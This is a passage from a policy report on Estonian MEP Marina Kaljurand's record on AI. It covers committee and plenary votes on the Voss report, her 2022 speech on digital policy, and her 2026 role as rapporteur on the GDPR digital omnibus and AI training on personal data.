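| S&D | 6 in favour: Benifei, García del Blanco, Kumpula-Natri, Mikser, Nica, Schaldemose |
| Renew Europe | 5 in favour |
| Greens/EFA | 3 in favour |
| Non-attached | 2 in favour |
| The Left | 2 against: Pernando Barrena Arza, Sandra Pereira |
| Identity and Democracy | 3 abstentions |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3 abstentions |

Kaljurand is neither on the attendance list nor among the voters. Birgit Sippel, one of AIDA's two S&D vice-chairs, is on the attendance list but not among the voters. Most members took part remotely. Three of the five in the room were the Estonians Ansip, Mikser and Riho Terras, who all voted for the report.

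Ansip, Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur, called the result "a good vision paper", according to IEU Monitoring. The Left had argued in its amendments that sorting AI by risk could not adequately protect human rights, because low-risk systems would escape proper oversight and even the high-risk category would not deal with some dangers. The group wanted a check on fundamental rights before any system reached the market, and a ban on systems that directly contradict those rights. The final report still sorted AI by risk. This is the most likely reason The Left voted against a text that contained some of its own wording, although its amendments date from three months before the vote.

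### The plenary vote

The Parliament debated the report on 3 May 2022 and adopted it the same day by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament sets out a roadmap to 2030 for closing the EU's*. Kaljurand could vote this time. The list of her plenary speeches includes none from the debate.

Only Kaljurand's own entry in the roll call would establish whether she supported the report. All six S&D voters in the committee had voted in favour, but members do not always follow their group, and 631 votes in a chamber of 705 seats mean that some 70 members did not vote. *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, on HowTheyVote.eu, a site that tracks the Parliament's roll-call votes, gives the same totals. A written explanation of her vote, if she gave one, would be the only direct evidence of her reasons.

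## Kaljurand's own record on AI, 2020 to 2026

Outside AIDA, Kaljurand has treated AI mainly as a privacy and data protection issue. In June 2022 she told an audience of librarians that the AI Act might ban the use of AI for biometric mass surveillance. Since early 2026 she has been LIBE's rapporteur on a proposed law that would, among other things, make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. She wants to keep the current legal definition of personal data, but it is less clear whether she would accept the proposed rule on AI training.

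### Speeches and amendments

Parltrack's *Plenary speeches of Marina KALJURAND* lists 51 speeches, and only one of the debates has AI in its title. That debate, in October 2020, covered six reports. Three were about the planned Digital Services Act (DSA), now the EU's main law on online platforms, and three were about AI, covering its ethics, liability for the harm it causes, and intellectual property. Kaljurand was S&D's shadow rapporteur on a digital services report, so she may have spent most of her speaking time on the DSA. The debate's title does not show whether she mentioned AI.

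Most of her other speeches were about foreign policy, especially Russia's war against Ukraine, Georgia, and the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Fewer dealt with digital subjects such as spyware, terrorist content online and data transfers to the United States. She spoke on the EU's cyber defence in October 2021 and later on cyberattacks after the invasion of Ukraine. Both subjects continue her earlier diplomatic work, but AI appears in neither title, and the AI Act appears in none of the 51 titles. The list is incomplete for recent years, though. It lacks a February 2026 speech on Ukraine that is recorded on the European Parliament's *Marina KALJURAND* page.

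Amendments would be better evidence of Kaljurand's views than debate titles, because they contain the exact wording a member supported. The most useful would be any she signed on the AI Act or on the Parliament's earlier reports about AI and ethics, policing and consumer protection. But members often sign amendments together, so a shared signature shows that a member supported the text, not necessarily that she wrote it.

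### The 2022 address to librarians

Kaljurand gave her fullest public account of digital policy in a speech to the annual meeting of Europe's national librarians in Ankara in June 2022, about seven weeks after the Parliament adopted the Voss report. Only a few paragraphs of the eleven-page text, *The Digital Agenda and Responsibilities of Big Tech Companies* (2022), discuss AI.

She said the AI Act, which the Parliament was still debating, would sort AI systems into four levels of risk and apply to small developers as well as large companies. One of the main concerns was biometric mass surveillance. She said facial recognition could make it impossible to remain anonymous in public, so it was "possible" that the law would prohibit such uses to protect fundamental rights. She also thought the Act would give developers more confidence to build trustworthy systems.

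This was more specific than S&D's contribution to the April 2021 hearing, which had not mentioned surveillance. It also differed sharply from Voss's draft, which supported real-time facial recognition by the police. But Kaljurand was describing what the negotiations might produce, and she did not say that she would vote for a ban or specify which uses it should cover.

She mentioned neither AIDA nor the Voss report, but she summarised INGE's final report in some detail and used "we" for its recommendations, such as more public money for independent media and fact-checkers. That fits her seat as a substitute on INGE. But the "we" is not good evidence of what she did personally, because she used it for the Parliament and LIBE in general. She also presented the GDPR as the most noteworthy example of her committee's work, although the EU adopted it in 2016, three years before she was elected.

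The rest of the address was about digital policy in general, but two parts were closely related to AI. The first was about recommender systems, the algorithms that decide what people see on social media. Kaljurand said platforms were promoting sensational news at the expense of good journalism, media diversity and users' mental health. She welcomed a DSA rule that requires the largest platforms to offer a version of these systems that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict what someone will like or do). She also supported the DSA's ban on using sensitive data to target advertising.

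The second was about surveillance. She warned that Pegasus, spyware that can extract everything on a mobile phone, had made advanced surveillance available to any client of an unregulated industry. She wanted governments to consider a global moratorium on such tools. She was also wary of democracies. She singled out the United States for government mass surveillance, and recalled that the Parliament had asked the Commission not to approve a new arrangement for sending Europeans' data there without meaningful safeguards. S&D's 2021 call for an AI agreement with "like-minded partners" contained no such reservation.

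She criticised technology companies' monopolies and wanted lawmakers to anticipate the next dominant firms as well as regulate the current ones. But she said the interests of large companies and citizens were not always opposed. Her example was a proposal she had handled for S&D, which would make platforms remove terrorist content within an hour. The companies had warned that such a short deadline would lead them to delete legal posts too, and she thought lawmakers should listen to that kind of expertise.

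She named Russia and China as the main sources of foreign interference, and said that a successful attack on one member state's election could cast doubt on the whole European Parliament. She did not discuss the argument Stamos had made to AIDA and INGE a year earlier, that most online disinformation is domestic. At the end she quoted Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who had said that if Europe did not lead on digital technology, it would have to follow standards set by others. The Voss report makes much the same argument, so Kaljurand and Voss seem to have agreed on this point.

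Kaljurand said the main difficulty with the GDPR was enforcement rather than the text, because national data protection authorities were short of money and staff. In 2026 she became responsible for LIBE's response to a proposal to change that text.

### Rapporteur on the digital omnibus

Kaljurand first had a smaller role on AI legislation. In September 2024 she became a shadow rapporteur for a committee opinion on the AI Liability Directive, a proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI, according to MP of the Week's *Marina KALJURAND* (2026). The Commission later withdrew the proposal.

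In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", two proposals to simplify the EU's digital rules. One amended the AI Act and is already law. Governments gave it final approval on 29 June 2026, and it postpones the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 when the AI is part of another product, as the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) reported. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, was LIBE's rapporteur on the AI Act proposal.

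Kaljurand is rapporteur for the other part, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws on data and privacy. Stieffatre, in *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*, listed her appointment alongside those of the shadow rapporteurs. Because the file is a draft law, she can influence binding rules in a way that no member of AIDA could through that committee. She shares the file with the industry committee, whose rapporteur is Aura Salla of the EPP. Table.Media's *Aura Salla is named rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported the choice in February. Their joint draft is a compromise between the two committees, so not every line in it reflects Kaljurand's own view.

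MP of the Week, which collects members' declared meetings, lists 38 that Kaljurand held on the omnibus between 14 January and 21 May 2026. About half were with companies or trade associations, among them Apple, Microsoft and IBM. She met noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems, three times, including the day after her committee's first hearing on the proposal. She also met the data protection authorities and Commission officials.

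### Training AI on personal data

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for whatever it does with personal data. Consent is one basis. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, which companies may not use unless one of a list of exceptions applies.

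The Commission wanted two changes that matter for AI, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The law would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI systems, subject to conditions. It would also narrow the definition of personal data. Data in which codes replace names would no longer count as personal for a company that had no means of identifying the people.

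The second change could have the larger effect, because the GDPR does not apply to data that is not personal, while a company that relies on legitimate interest must still follow the rest of the GDPR.

Kaljurand's clearest statement on AI came at LIBE's hearing on 26 January 2026, where she objected to a provision that would let AI developers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. According to Andrews in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, she said the provision implied that AI processing was safer than other processing and "requires less safeguards". The GDPR would then lose its technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever technology a company uses. Ermert, in *Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI*, reported the same objection but described the provision more broadly, as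 a privilege for AI companies to use sensitive data.

Ana Gallego Torres, the head of the Commission's justice department, replied that developing AI would not count as a legitimate interest in itself, and that a company would still have to justify its interest under the existing test. This reasonably addresses the fear that AI companies would get automatic permission, but it doesn't really answer Kaljurand's question about sensitive data, for which legitimate interest alone is not enough.

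A better argument for the provision is that a developer often has to know who belongs to an ethnic or religious group to find out whether a system treats that group unfairly. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, includes reducing bias among the areas where developers and the people whose data they use want the same thing. Kaljurand's objection still has force if the exception has weaker safeguards than other sensitive uses, or if companies can keep the data for other purposes.

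### Objections to the Commission's plan and to Kaljurand's position

In February the EU's data protection authorities supported what became Kaljurand's position on the definition. The EDPB, the board of national authorities, and the EDPS, the supervisor for the EU's own institutions, "strongly" urged lawmakers not to change it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They argued that the change went further than the EU Court of Justice had gone in its judgments. They also warned that companies might look for loopholes, according to a summary of their joint opinion by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Commission disagrees about the case law. Its justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still maintained in November that the proposals took account of the Court's judgments and the board's opinions.

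The authorities considered the clause on AI training unnecessary because the board had already confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interest. CERRE agreed that consent is not the only possible basis, but still counted the clause as one of three "genuine gains" in the package because legal uncertainty had held back European AI development.

Schrems sees a much larger change. He warned that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). He probably overstates the effect of the clause alone if the authorities are right that the law already permits some training without consent. But an explicit clause could encourage many more companies to train on data without consent, and the right to object is of little use to people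 who do not know that a company has their data.

Kaljurand and Salla published their joint draft on 25 June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that the draft largely kept the safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions from an earlier LIBE draft. An early version would also have reversed some of the Commission's measures to ease compliance, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*.

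The Advertising Information Group, a trade body, mentioned "tighter limits on use of data for advertising, profiling and AI training". The phrase follows a reference to data intermediation services, businesses that help others share data. The limits may therefore apply only to those businesses, in which case the phrase doesn't fully answer the training question.

On 1 July Kaljurand said that the omnibus should not amend the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). She also criticised the member states' governments for failing to agree on the package and warned that more delay could weaken it. Her position on the definition would keep more training data under the GDPR, but it does not show whether she would accept legitimate interest as a basis for using that data, remove the clause as unnecessary, or add conditions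 to it.

### Where the file stands in December 2026

The governments agreed their position on 21 October. They sided with Kaljurand on the definition, at least formally, but, to make AI training easier, added rules on replacing names with codes. They also accepted training on data that still identifies people, on the basis of legitimate interest and with a right to object, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* for the German site netzpolitik.org. The privacy group noyb called this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Estonia, Kaljurand's country, voted against the position with Germany and Austria. Rudl gave some of Germany's reasons, including the lack of an impact assessment, but not Estonia's.

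The Parliament has not adopted a position. Tar reported that the rapporteurs presented their draft on 13 July and that negotiations on amendments would follow after the summer. Members tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which the advocacy site GDPR-OMNIBUS has scored by whether they strengthen or weaken privacy. Its *Data Privacy Ranking* gives S&D +12 and the EPP −224. Voss has the lowest score of any member, and Salla's is also negative. The scores reflect the site's own judgements and favour groups that tabled few amendments, but the gap suggests that Kaljurand will struggle to find a majority for strong safeguards with the EPP, the largest group.

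The Parliament and the governments cannot begin their final negotiations until the Parliament has a position. Rudl expected one in February 2027, and McGrath hoped for one in the first quarter. Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's office, expected the Parliament's talks to continue beyond February, according to Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

The delay may be longer. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business confederation lobbying for more simplification, reported in *Digital Omnibus* in December that divisions within the EPP had led the Parliament to pause its talks. In *Notes from the IAPP Europe* on 3 December, Pliauškaitė wrote only that the proposal was still going through the legislative process. For now, companies that train AI on Europeans' personal data must still comply with the existing GDPR.
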